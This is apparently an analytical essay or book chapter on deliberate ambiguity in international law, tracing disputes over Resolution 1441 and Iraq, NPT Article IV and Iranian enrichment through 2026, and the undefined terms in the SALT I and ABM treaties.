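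In an advisory opinion in July 2024, the International Court of Justice found that Israel's continued presence in the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. The court relied on the ban on acquiring territory by force and on the Palestinians' right to self-determination. It mentioned Resolution 242 but did not decide what the missing "the" before "territories" meant. Three of the judges who dissented from the finding of unlawfulness objected that the majority had given too little weight to the resolution's link between withdrawal and Israel's security.

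Lynk, in *Conceived in Law*, had earlier argued that international law clarifies the ambiguity over withdrawal. The court's opinion partly supports him. Even when drafters leave a clause open, a court can reach the same question through general rules of law. The rest of the document can also make an open clause favour one side. Byers cites a World Trade Organization agreement that lets states exclude plants from patents but requires them to protect plant varieties by patents or some other effective system. Because the agreement aims to strengthen intellectual property, he expects its purpose to help the states that want more protection.

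### Silence about who decides in Resolution 1441

Resolution 1441 set out what Iraq had to do about its suspected chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but its drafters left open who would determine that Iraq had failed to comply and who could then authorise a war.

The dispute began with two older resolutions. In 1990, Resolution 678 authorised states to use force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area. In 1991, Resolution 687 set the terms of a ceasefire, which included Iraqi disarmament. By the autumn of 2002, the United States was threatening to invade, and the Council spent eight weeks negotiating a new text, Resolution 1441, which it adopted unanimously on 8 November.

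Resolution 1441 declared Iraq to be in "material breach" of its obligations. In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other parties suspend or end a treaty, but the term had no settled meaning in United Nations law. The resolution gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, requiring it to disclose its weapons programmes within 30 days and cooperate with inspectors. The Council would "convene immediately" if the inspectors reported a failure to comply. The resolution also recalled the Council's warnings that Iraq would face "serious consequences".

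Even the definition of a further material breach was uncertain. Lib Dem Voice's *Was the 2003 invasion of Iraq illegal?* quotes the relevant paragraph, which defines it as false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration "and" a failure to comply. A lawyer could therefore argue that a false declaration alone was not enough.

Byers sets out the arguments for and against the view that the resolution allowed an invasion without another vote.

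| Point in dispute | Argument that no further vote was needed | Argument that one was needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Material breach" | A material breach of the ceasefire revived the authority to use force given in 1990 | The ceasefire had ended that authority, and Resolution 1441 gave a breach no specific legal effect |
| Who could act on a breach | The states that had received the 1990 authority could use it again | The ceasefire was between Iraq and the Council, so individual states could not revive the authority |
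| "Serious consequences" | After a "final opportunity", this was a warning of force | The Council normally authorises force with the words "all necessary means" |
| The duty to meet and "consider the situation" | The Council had to discuss a breach, but the drafters did not write "decide" | The Council kept control of the matter and had yet to choose a response |

The meaning of "consider" became so important that most of Brollowski's (2010) submission to Britain's Iraq Inquiry was about it. The drafting record did not settle the question, because some members had failed to obtain a requirement for a second decision and the United States and Britain had failed to obtain an express authorisation.

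At the vote on resolution 1441, the American and British ambassadors said that it contained no "automaticity" on the use of force, and China, France and Russia said so in a joint statement, but the two groups meant different things. The United States and Britain meant that the Council would meet before any war, while the other three meant that a breach could not lead to war unless the Council took a position.

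The American ambassador added that the resolution would not prevent a state from defending itself or enforcing earlier resolutions if the Council failed to act decisively. He also said that any member state could report a breach, while the joint statement mentioned only reports from the heads of the two inspection bodies. The speeches therefore recorded the disagreement in more detail but did not resolve it.

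### From the vote to the invasion

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002. They found little, and they disagreed with the US government about whether Iraq was cooperating enough. In February 2003, Britain, the United States and Spain proposed a second resolution, mainly because the British government needed it for domestic political support.

Byers cites press reports that the French ambassador in Washington privately advised the Americans not to seek a second resolution. If they went to war without asking for one, he reportedly warned, the legality would be "hazy", but if they asked and failed, nobody would doubt that the war was illegal. These reports are second-hand, but they are good evidence that France understood how the ambiguity worked. A state that relies on an ambiguous term takes a risk when it asks the other parties to settle its meaning. On 17 March the sponsors abandoned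 the second resolution without putting it to a vote.

Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, changed his advice on the use of force between January and March 2003. In a January draft, he advised that Resolution 1441 did not revive the authority to use force without a further Council decision. On 7 March he wrote that a second resolution would be the safest course, though one could make a "reasonable case" for acting without it. On 17 March, three days before the invasion began, he told Parliament that the authority "has revived and so continues today", and left out his earlier doubts.

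Goldsmith attributed his change of mind partly to talks with British and American negotiators, who told him that France had understood during the drafting that a second decision was unnecessary. He did not ask the French, so his legal conclusion depended heavily on British and American recollections of what France had accepted. The ambiguity had suited all fifteen ambassadors in November, but it became much harder to accept once orders had to be given. The British armed forces and civil service wanted a plain statement that the war was lawful, and "a reasonable case" was not enough.

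Sir John Chilcot's inquiry reported in 2016. It did not rule on whether the war was legal, which it said only a properly constituted court could do, but it found the circumstances in which the government decided it had a legal basis "far from satisfactory". Resolution 1441 did not say who should decide whether Iraq had committed further breaches, and in effect the prime minister, Tony Blair, decided himself. The inquiry also criticised the lack of a clear basis for his decision.

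### Did the ambiguity in Resolution 1441 do any good?

Byers argues that intentional ambiguity can be a "legal safety valve". In his view, opponents of the war expected the United States to invade regardless of what the Council did. An ambiguous resolution might delay the invasion and give Iraq time to comply. It would also let Washington justify a war by citing earlier resolutions instead of claiming a new right to attack states that might become dangerous later. President Bush had begun to claim such a right in June 2002. Byers feared that a war fought on that basis alone would damage the general rules on the use of force.

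Byers thinks each government probably believed its own reading, because international lawyers disagree about how to interpret Council resolutions. Michael Wood, then the legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, favoured looking at what the Council was trying to achieve. Byers thinks this approach leads fairly easily to presuming that the Council wanted its demands enforced. The German scholar Jochen Frowein argued that a resolution should be read as allowing force only if it does so clearly, since the target state had no part in writing it. But the method did not determine the answer, since Wood himself told the inquiry that he had considered the invasion contrary to international law.

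The evidence that Resolution 1441 usefully delayed the invasion is modest. Just over four months passed between the vote and the invasion, and inspectors worked in Iraq for most of that time. But the United States was still moving troops to the region during those months, so it might not have invaded much sooner without a resolution.

Byers has a better case on the general rules. When the war began, the American and British letters to the Council relied mainly on the earlier resolutions and not on a broad right of pre-emptive attack, as he would have predicted. This evidence isn't decisive, because the two governments had already used a version of the revival argument to justify bombing Iraq in 1998 and might have used it again without Resolution 1441.

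The largest difficulty comes from Byers's own account of Britain. He says that the ambiguity gave Blair's government an "essential fallback" with a sceptical public, and that Blair's support may have been decisive in persuading Americans that the war was necessary. If both claims are right, the ambiguity may have made the war more likely. A text that required a second vote would have left Blair with a much weaker legal case, and he might have been unable to send British troops. The United States might still have invaded alone, but if Byers counts the protection of the rules as a benefit, he must also count this possible harm.

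The invasion's opponents may have had no better text available. Byers says that the choice in November 2002 was between an ambiguous resolution and none. The Head of Legal blog argues that the invasion was neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful. This uncertainty was probably better for France than a precedent for pre-emptive war. It was worth much less to a government that mainly wanted to prevent the invasion, because the state with the army could act on its own reading while the others could only object.

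The dispute also made other governments more careful. Byers notes that the Council worded its next major resolutions on Iraq, in May and October 2003, so tightly that they left little room to claim it had retroactively approved the war. The Council still used open wording on weapons in 2015, when Resolution 2231 only "called upon" Iran to refrain from certain missile work.

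## The right to peaceful nuclear energy and the dispute over Iranian enrichment

Resolution 2231 endorsed a nuclear deal with Iran that followed more than a decade of argument, much of it about one sentence in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any. Article IV protects members' civil nuclear programmes, and this protection helped persuade states without nuclear weapons to join.

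Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination and ..." (UNODA, *Text of the Treaty*). Article I bars the nuclear powers from passing on nuclear weapons, and Article II bars the other members from making or acquiring them.

The sentence does not mention uranium enrichment or the reprocessing of spent fuel, so governments disagree about whether the right includes them. They also disagree about whether a state keeps the right after it breaks its safeguards agreement, which allows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check the state's nuclear material. Article III requires these agreements, but Article IV refers only to Articles I and II.

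### Why one plant can serve a reactor or a bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. To enrich uranium, a plant turns it into a gas and feeds it through fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges, which push the heavier atoms towards the wall. Each machine separates the two forms only slightly, so operators connect hundreds of them. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while bomb designers prefer about 90 percent.

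The same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. A plant must remove about 809 of the other atoms to reach 3.67 percent uranium-235, but only about 183 more to reach 90 percent. Engineers measure the effort more exactly as separative work, which follows a similar pattern. The table assumes that the plant's waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 and that the leftovers from later stages go back in as natural uranium.

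| Uranium-235 content | Typical use | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 0% |
| 3.67% | Power reactor fuel | 73% |
| 20% | Research reactor fuel | 92% |
| 60% | Very few civilian uses | 98% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

An enrichment plant that can fuel one large power reactor could instead make enough weapons-grade uranium for roughly 20 bombs a year. Reprocessing also has both civilian and military uses, because the plutonium it extracts from spent fuel can go into new fuel or a weapon. Inspectors can measure a plant's current output, but they can't tell from its machines how the government plans to use the plant later.

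### What the drafters left out

The American and Soviet draft treaties of 1965 had no article on peaceful uses. States without the bomb, including West Germany, Japan and Italy, worried that the treaty would hold back their nuclear industries. Others wanted tighter controls. In early 1966 Alva Myrdal, Sweden's chief disarmament negotiator, described the route to a bomb as a ladder with many rungs and asked on which one the treaty should stop a state. The drafters never specified one, and prohibited the "manufacture" of nuclear weapons without defining when manufacture begins.

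The United States and the Soviet Union included the "inalienable right" in the identical drafts they submitted in August 1967. Several states wanted more. Mexico pressed for a duty to share technology, which contributed to the second paragraph of Article IV and its promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information (quoted in Pandey 2026). Spain asked for an explicit reference to the entire technology of reactors and fuels, but did not get it.

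The delegates considered naming the fuel cycle but kept a general phrase, a choice the Chinese lawyer Xinjun Zhang calls intentional ambiguity in *The Riddle of "Inalienable Right"* (2006). The failure of Spain's proposal is good evidence that suppliers refused a duty to hand over enrichment technology, but much weaker evidence that the treaty bars a state from building its own enrichment plant.

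The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on peaceful nuclear explosions suggests that the right to peaceful nuclear energy may include enrichment. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear charges, and Brazil and India wanted to keep that option. The treaty's drafters still banned all "nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose. They were able to ban a technology with both civil and military uses when they agreed to, but they did not ban enrichment.

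William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told the Senate in July 1968 that enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II as long as it was under safeguards. West Germany declared when it signed in 1969 that the treaty must not hamper its civil nuclear work, and it soon joined Britain and the Netherlands in building centrifuges.

The leading drafters thus understood that the treaty permitted enrichment under safeguards, but they left open whether other states had to respect enrichment as a right. This probably suited the United States, which dominated the Western market for enriched uranium and did not want to draw attention to a right to compete with it. Banning enrichment might have kept West Germany and Japan out of the treaty.

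### The readings of Article IV

Iran reads the article broadly. In *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna claims an inalienable right to "a full national nuclear fuel cycle" and maintains that safeguards must not affect that right. Iran can point to the article's wording, which attaches no exceptions to "production" and "use" and gives the right to "all the Parties." The words "without discrimination" also make it hard to justify letting Japan enrich while forbidding Iran to do so. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, support Iran's reading.

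They can also cite later agreements and practice. The NPT review conferences of 2000 and 2010 agreed by consensus to respect each country's fuel-cycle policies. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil enrich uranium under safeguards, and other parties generally accept this as lawful.

The United States has usually taken a narrower view. Wendy Sherman, its chief negotiator with Iran, told the Senate in October 2013 that Article IV did not mention enrichment. On this reading, a state can exercise its right to nuclear energy by buying fuel abroad. American writers also appeal to the treaty's purpose. *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Spring, 2006), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, weighs the right against the treaty's central aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

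Foster's testimony makes it difficult to argue that the treaty forbids enrichment. The United States has a stronger argument that permission is weaker than a right. Under the *Lotus* principle, a state may enrich because the treaty does not prohibit it, but a later rule can take that freedom away. The wording of Article IV gives this argument some support. Spring describes the article as "granting" a right, but its opening words only prevent anyone from interpreting *this treaty* as affecting one. They do not protect enrichment from the Security Council, whose binding decisions prevail over other treaties under the UN Charter.

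European governments took a middle position, accepting that Iran had rights under the treaty but insisting that it exercise them in line with its obligations. Their case was weakened because Article IV does not mention Article III, which covers safeguards. The parties largely fixed this in 1995 by agreeing that states must exercise the right in conformity with Article III as well. This makes the middle position the most persuasive of these readings. But the 1995 text does not specify whether a state that breaks its safeguards agreement loses the right, or for how long.

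The gap mattered because Iran had broken its agreement. In 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had concealed nuclear activities for about 18 years. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment voluntarily, and in November 2004 the four governments agreed to negotiate a long-term settlement with "objective guarantees" that the programme was peaceful. The Europeans believed that only an end to enrichment could provide such a guarantee, while Iran thought close inspection of an enrichment plant would be enough. When the Europeans proposed in August 2005 that Iran give up making its own fuel, it refused and restarted the plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. The ambiguous phrase had allowed nine months of talks, but the two sides had made little progress on what would count as an objective guarantee.

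The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance that September. From July 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and the Council later imposed sanctions. Iran called the demand illegitimate, arguing that no one could take away an inalienable right.

### From a disputed right to agreed numbers

By November 2013, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany were negotiating an interim deal with it, but Washington would not recognise a right to enrich. A week before they finished, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, suggested that nobody needed to recognise the right, because it was inalienable. Iran could therefore sign a text without that recognition and keep its legal position.

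The 24 November deal said that a final settlement would involve "a mutually defined enrichment program". It also mentioned Iran's right to nuclear energy under the NPT, in conformity with its obligations. That day, the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said the agreement did not recognise a right to enrich, while Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, said it did.

The contradiction caused little trouble because the parties had used ambiguous wording only to describe the later settlement. Iran's obligations for the next six months were precise. It stopped enriching above 5 percent, diluted or converted its stock of nearly 20 percent uranium, and installed no more centrifuges. Under the bargaining model, a damaging dispute was unlikely during the interim deal because nobody had to act on the disputed phrase before the next negotiation.

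The final agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, repeated the general language about rights, but it also set limits that inspectors could check without deciding whether Iran had a right to enrich or had been granted a concession. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, or the equivalent in other forms. At 3.67 percent, that is about a quarter of the amount that would have to be enriched further to make a bomb. For ten years, Iran could use no more than 5,060 centrifuges to enrich uranium.

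Even the numerical limits needed some interpretation. Iranian plants contained low-enriched residues that were hard to recover, and it was unclear from the text whether these counted towards the 300 kilograms allowed. A commission of the deal's participants agreed to exclude some of them. The states could settle this small technical question because they had already agreed on the limit and had a body for discussing how to apply it.

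The limits worked while the deal held. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) points out that the United States left in 2018 even though Iran was complying. In July 2019 Iran exceeded both the stockpile and the enrichment limits. The limits were precise, Iran announced that it had exceeded them, and inspectors confirmed it, so nobody disputed the facts. But the deal left room to argue about whether Iran was entitled to respond in this way. Iran cited a clause that let it stop performing its commitments if sanctions returned, while the Europeans denied that the clause justified what it did.

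### From "shall not" to "called upon"

The wording on Iran's missiles was much looser than the wording on its uranium. In Resolution 1929 of 2010, the Security Council decided that Iran "shall not" undertake any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". The United States wanted to keep this ban in 2015, while Iran, Russia and China wanted to end it. In Resolution 2231, the Council instead "called upon" Iran to refrain for up to eight years from activity related to missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering nuclear weapons.

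The new verb made it doubtful that Iran had any duty, and the added word "designed" changed which missiles the clause covered. Resolution 1929 covered a missile built for a conventional warhead if a nuclear one of the same size and weight would also fit. Under Resolution 2231, Iran could reply that nobody had designed the missile for that purpose. Western governments judged the design by range and payload, and treated a missile that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres as inherently capable of delivering a nuclear weapon.

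The responses to Iranian missile tests a few months apart show how much the change mattered. Iran launched a new missile in October 2015, when the old ban was still in force, and a UN panel of experts found that the launch violated it. In March 2016, after the new wording took effect, Iran launched several more. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the launches were "inconsistent with" Resolution 2231 but avoided calling them a violation. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that a state could ignore a call but not violate one, and the Council took no action.

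Churkin had the better legal argument about the verb, since the Council usually writes "calls upon" for requests and "decides" or "shall" for obligations. The Western states probably knew the wording was weak but accepted it because Russia could veto a binding ban and they cared more about the uranium limits. The bargain still caused political trouble later, when President Trump gave Iran's missiles as one reason for leaving the deal. The missile provision lapsed in October 2023.

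### The disputed return of UN sanctions

Resolution 2231 contained a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the earlier UN sanctions. A "JCPOA participant State" (the JCPOA is the 2015 nuclear agreement) could notify the Council that another participant was significantly failing to perform its commitments. Unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they would return. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, which a permanent member could use to bring the sanctions back but not to stop their return.

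In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to use the procedure. Its lawyers pointed to a paragraph of the resolution that still listed the United States by name as a participant. Other governments replied that a state could not take part in an agreement it had left, and that Trump had announced the end of American "participation" in his 2018 order. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the American claim. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government acted on this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

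The American argument was not an absurd reading of the list of participants, but it failed because nearly everyone whose cooperation the sanctions required thought it was made in bad faith. The drafters had foreseen that Iran might break the deal, but apparently not that a state might leave it and then claim a participant's powers.

Britain, France and Germany were in a stronger position when they started the procedure on 28 August 2025, because they had never left the nuclear deal. By then Iran had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium to 60 percent. On 19 September only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

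Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the Europeans had failed to honour their economic commitments and had not properly completed the deal's dispute procedure, which the Europeans said they had started in January 2020. In October 2025 the three governments declared that Resolution 2231 had expired, as it would have without the European action. Western governments therefore consider Iran legally bound to suspend enrichment and obey the "shall not" on missiles, while Moscow and Beijing do not. An unambiguous Article IV would not have resolved this disagreement, which is about whether the procedure was valid.

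### Enrichment and war in 2026

Israel bombed Iran for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States joined in by striking Iranian nuclear sites. Iran and the United States had held five rounds of talks earlier that year. According to Reuters' *Iran insists on right to enrichment, ready for confidence-building*, the talks had stalled mainly over enrichment inside Iran. Iran says it has not enriched uranium since the strikes.

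When talks resumed in February 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran could never accept "zero enrichment". But a regional diplomat told Reuters that Iran would discuss the level and purity of enrichment if it could enrich on its own soil. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* describes a reported Iranian plan to suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and then enrich to only 1.5 percent. American negotiators demanded a permanent agreement and the dismantling of Iran's three main sites. Iran seems to have cared more about keeping the right to enrich than about how much enriched uranium it produced.

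On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. A truce in April also left a term unsettled, and a dispute soon began over whether the truce covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting the Iranian-backed militia Hezbollah. Iran and the Pakistani mediators said it did. AP's *Iranian official says US ‘maximalist’ demands stall face-to-face talks* (2026) reports that Israel and later the United States said it did not, that Israel bombed Beirut, and that Iran announced it was closing the Strait of Hormuz again.

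The NPT's review conference, which usually meets every five years and works by consensus, took place during this truce. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to be singled out. It also objected that the conference president had removed a condemnation of the attacks on its nuclear facilities.

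The disputed sentence was clear, and it stated a duty that Iran had accepted when it joined the treaty and had promised again in 2015 in almost the same words. Iran objected to being named in a text that did not name the states that had bombed it. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, had already dealt with other disputes by deleting the relevant passages, including those on North Korea and on the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) explains that Viet thought the differences were too large to bridge with careful wording. Viet decided not to put the draft to the conference, so neither government had to block it openly.

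Elbahtimy thinks that other disputes might have defeated the draft even without the paragraph on Iran. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues. The failure and the discarded draft left the legal meaning of Article IV unchanged, but the parties lost an opportunity to clarify it.

The United States and Iran returned to open wording a month later. On 17 June their presidents signed the Islamabad memorandum, which NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reproduces. This time the ceasefire clause said "including in Lebanon", but the nuclear clauses settled much less. The two governments agreed "to discuss the issue of enrichment" within a framework that they would define in a final deal, and Iran would maintain the "status quo" of its programme until then.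 The text did not address Iran's missiles.

TRT Haber's *İran'dan anlaşma açıklaması* reports that an Iranian official told Reuters Iran had undertaken not to enrich until a final deal. That is the natural meaning of "status quo", since Iran had already stopped. But AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* reports that, before the signing, Iran's official news agency had said Iran would press for its right to enrich in the final agreement. Both positions fit the text, because a pause in enrichment does not settle whether Iran may enrich later.

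The memorandum was more specific about uranium that Iran had already enriched. Iran would at least dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. In a briefing quoted in The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU*, a senior American official nevertheless called this a commitment to "destroying the nuclear dust". Dilution doesn't destroy uranium, and a country with working centrifuges can enrich it again. Davenport (2026) adds in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Trump still appeared to want the diluted material sent abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. Trump also suggested that he might accept a 15-year suspension of future enrichment, but Iran wanted a shorter one.

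The ceasefire broke down after two weeks, when the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. The memorandum's 60-day period for reaching a nuclear deal ended on 17 August without one (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026).

The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to one unnamed source cited in the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Araghchi said a fair formula on enrichment was possible as part of a broader settlement, but ruled out sending Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium abroad. On 29 November he said there was nothing new to report in the talks, according to TASS's *Iran’s plan for reopening Strait of Hormuz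 still on table*.

### Wording, concealment and hostility

Brazil also enriches uranium under Article IV and, like Iran, once had a secret military nuclear programme. It abandoned the programme and accepted inspections before joining the NPT in 1998. In 2004 it hid its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors behind screens, saying it had to protect trade secrets. Within months, Brazil and the IAEA agreed on a way to check the uranium without a full view of the machines. Article IV was as open to interpretation for Brazil as for Iran, so its wording alone cannot explain why Iran's case led to sanctions and war.

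Iran's concealment explains much of the difference. Iran imported uranium from China in 1991 and later tested centrifuges with some of it without telling the IAEA. This broke its safeguards agreement however Article IV is read. Because of the secrecy, other governments no longer trusted Iran to stop at reactor fuel, which made the treaty's generous wording harder for them to accept. If the article had expressly allowed enrichment under safeguards, they would probably still have demanded that Iran suspend it.

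Drafters could not easily have prevented the damage that hostility between the United States and Iran did to the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States abandoned the deal even though its uranium limits were clear and Iran was observing them. Precise wording made Iran's later breaches obvious, but it couldn't keep either government in the deal.

The open terms did have effects. "Objective guarantees" let two sides negotiate for nine months about different things, and "called upon" left Western governments without a strong legal answer to Iran's missile tests. Iran could also make a respectable argument from Article IV that demanding zero enrichment took away something it already had. Araghchi told reporters in February that enrichment was a matter of "independence and dignity", which made a technical compromise harder to present as an even trade.

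An express ban in 1968 would have removed that argument, but it might also have kept some of the treaty's most important members from joining. The parties had a better opportunity to be precise after 2002, when they knew which activities they were arguing about, and the 2015 limits on uranium show that they could define them. But Araghchi's main complaint in November 2026 was about compliance. He asked what use an agreement would be if the other side violated it two months later and the war resumed.

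## Undefined limits in US–Soviet missile treaties and the nuclear test ban

In 1972, American and Soviet negotiators wanted to set numerical limits on large missiles, as the 2015 deal with Iran later did for centrifuges and uranium, but they could not agree on what made a missile "heavy". The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles and a treaty on defences against them that year. Both led to long arguments about where a limit lay. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has also led to such arguments because it bans nuclear explosions without defining them.

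### What counted as a "heavy" missile

The Interim Agreement froze the two missile forces for five years while the governments negotiated a fuller treaty. It counted launchers, because a satellite can see a silo more easily than the missile inside it. Article I barred both sides from building more silos for long-range missiles, and Article II barred them from converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones.

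American officials worried mainly about the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile. A big missile can carry more or bigger warheads, and they feared that the SS-9 could destroy American missiles in their silos. The United States had no modern missile of that size and did not want one, so a limit on heavy missiles would barely restrict it. The Soviet Union, however, was already developing a larger replacement for its SS-11, the biggest of the light missiles. *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (Koplow 1989), a study of how American governments reinterpret arms treaties, notes that Washington knew about the new missiles during the talks.

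The American delegation proposed 70 cubic metres as the dividing line between light and heavy missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), which is very critical of Soviet conduct, puts the volume of the SS-11 at 69 cubic metres. Almost any larger replacement would therefore have counted as heavy. The Soviet delegation refused and said the agreement did not need a definition.

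When the talks ended in May 1972, the Americans stated unilaterally, on the record, that they would treat as heavy any intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with a "volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM now operational". They added that they expected the Soviet side to take this into account. The Soviet delegation made clear that it did not agree.

By early 1975, the Soviet Union was replacing SS-11 missiles with the new SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres. The SS-19 was about 45 percent larger than the SS-11 and, though lighter than the SS-9, counted as a heavy missile under the American definition.

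The delegations had agreed on one numerical limit, that neither side could increase the dimensions of its silos by more than 10 to 15 percent. This did not help, because American intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had exceeded it. The limit was also unclear. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15 percent deeper adds 15 percent to its volume, making it 15 percent wider adds 32 percent, and doing both adds 52 percent. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told Congress that the limit applied to one dimension or to a combination of the two, but the agreed wording did not specify this.

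Several members of Congress complained that the Nixon administration had misled them. According to Koplow, officials never claimed that Moscow had accepted the American definition, but they gave the impression that the matter would cause no trouble. He says Henry Kissinger called the unilateral statement a "safeguard", but the Heritage Foundation quotes him as applying that word to the limit on silos. That description would be easier to defend, because both sides had agreed to the silo limit.

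The United States raised the SS-19 missile in the Standing Consultative Commission, the two governments' forum for compliance questions, but eventually accepted that it did not violate the agreement. Kissinger doubted "whether the United States can hold the Soviet Union responsible for its own statements".

His doubt was justified, because the statement had no legal weight without Soviet acceptance, and Moscow had rejected it. The rejection even strengthened the Soviet case, since it proved that the two sides had discussed a definition and failed to agree on one. Koplow cites critics who said that such statements merely showed the other side which issues were contentious.

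The SALT II treaty of 1979 defined a heavy missile as one whose launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and related equipment it could carry) exceeded that of the heaviest light missile either side had deployed at signing. The American statement of 1972 had used a similar formula, but the heaviest light missile was now the SS-19, the Soviet missile that had caused the dispute. The Soviet Union kept the SS-19, and the United States got a clear limit on later missiles. SALT II never entered into force, although both governments observed it informally until 1986.

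"Heavy" was vague rather than ambiguous. Everyone agreed that the SS-9 was heavy and the SS-11 was light, but they disagreed about a missile in between. The limit was still useful because it barred the Soviet Union from building more silos for missiles as large as the SS-9. But the chance of a dispute, *p* in the strait model, was close to 1. The United States signed even though it knew the Soviet Union was building a missile that would fall between the two sizes. Better satellites could not have prevented the dispute. SIPRI's *Verification* concludes that monitoring deters secret violations of military importance but does little to deter a state from acting on its own reading of an ambiguous clause.

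### The ABM Treaty and "other physical principles"

The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against long-range missiles. Its supporters thought that if neither side could block a retaliatory strike, neither would dare to attack first or need to keep building more missiles to overcome the other's defences. The treaty allowed each side two fixed, land-based defence sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one.

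Article V of the ABM Treaty barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that future defences might use lasers or particle beams. In Agreed Statement D, the two sides accepted that they would discuss specific limits on ABM systems "based on other physical principles" if such systems appeared, and that any new limits would require an amendment.

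For a decade this wording attracted little attention. In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme intended to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Some of its proposed weapons would operate in space. As SDI moved towards testing, Article V became an obstacle, and in October 1985 the administration adopted a broader reading of what the treaty allowed.

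The argument rested on reading the components listed in Article II as a complete list, so that "ABM system" meant a system using 1972 technology. On this reading, Article V did not apply to a laser in space, and the only rule left for such a laser was Agreed Statement D, which restricted deployment but did not mention development or testing. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, could reasonably add that if the treaty already covered future technology, it was not obvious why the negotiators needed a separate statement about it.

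Supporters of the original, narrow reading answered that the word "currently" showed that the list in Article II only described the systems of the day. On their view, Agreed Statement D still had a purpose, because Article III allowed fixed, land-based defences and a government might otherwise have claimed that it could put lasers at its permitted site. The two readings therefore differed on only one kind of system.

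| System | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor missile on an aircraft | No development, testing or deployment | The same |
| Laser at a fixed site on land | Development and testing allowed, deployment barred without an amendment | The same |
| Laser in space | No development, testing or deployment | Development and testing allowed, deployment barred without an amendment |

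Most of the senior American negotiators rejected the broad reading. Nitze was the only one who endorsed it and the only one working for the Reagan administration. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, said that amending the treaty to allow SDI would be like amending the law that enforced Prohibition to allow the sale of liquor. He suspected that the administration was trying to amend the treaty on its own because Moscow would not agree to a change.

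Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, gave the most detailed reply. He had access to the classified negotiating record. In three speeches in March 1987, he examined what the Nixon administration had told the Senate, how the parties had behaved since 1972 and what the negotiators had said to each other. He concluded that the new reading was historically wrong. Nixon later said that his administration had presented the narrow reading to the Senate.

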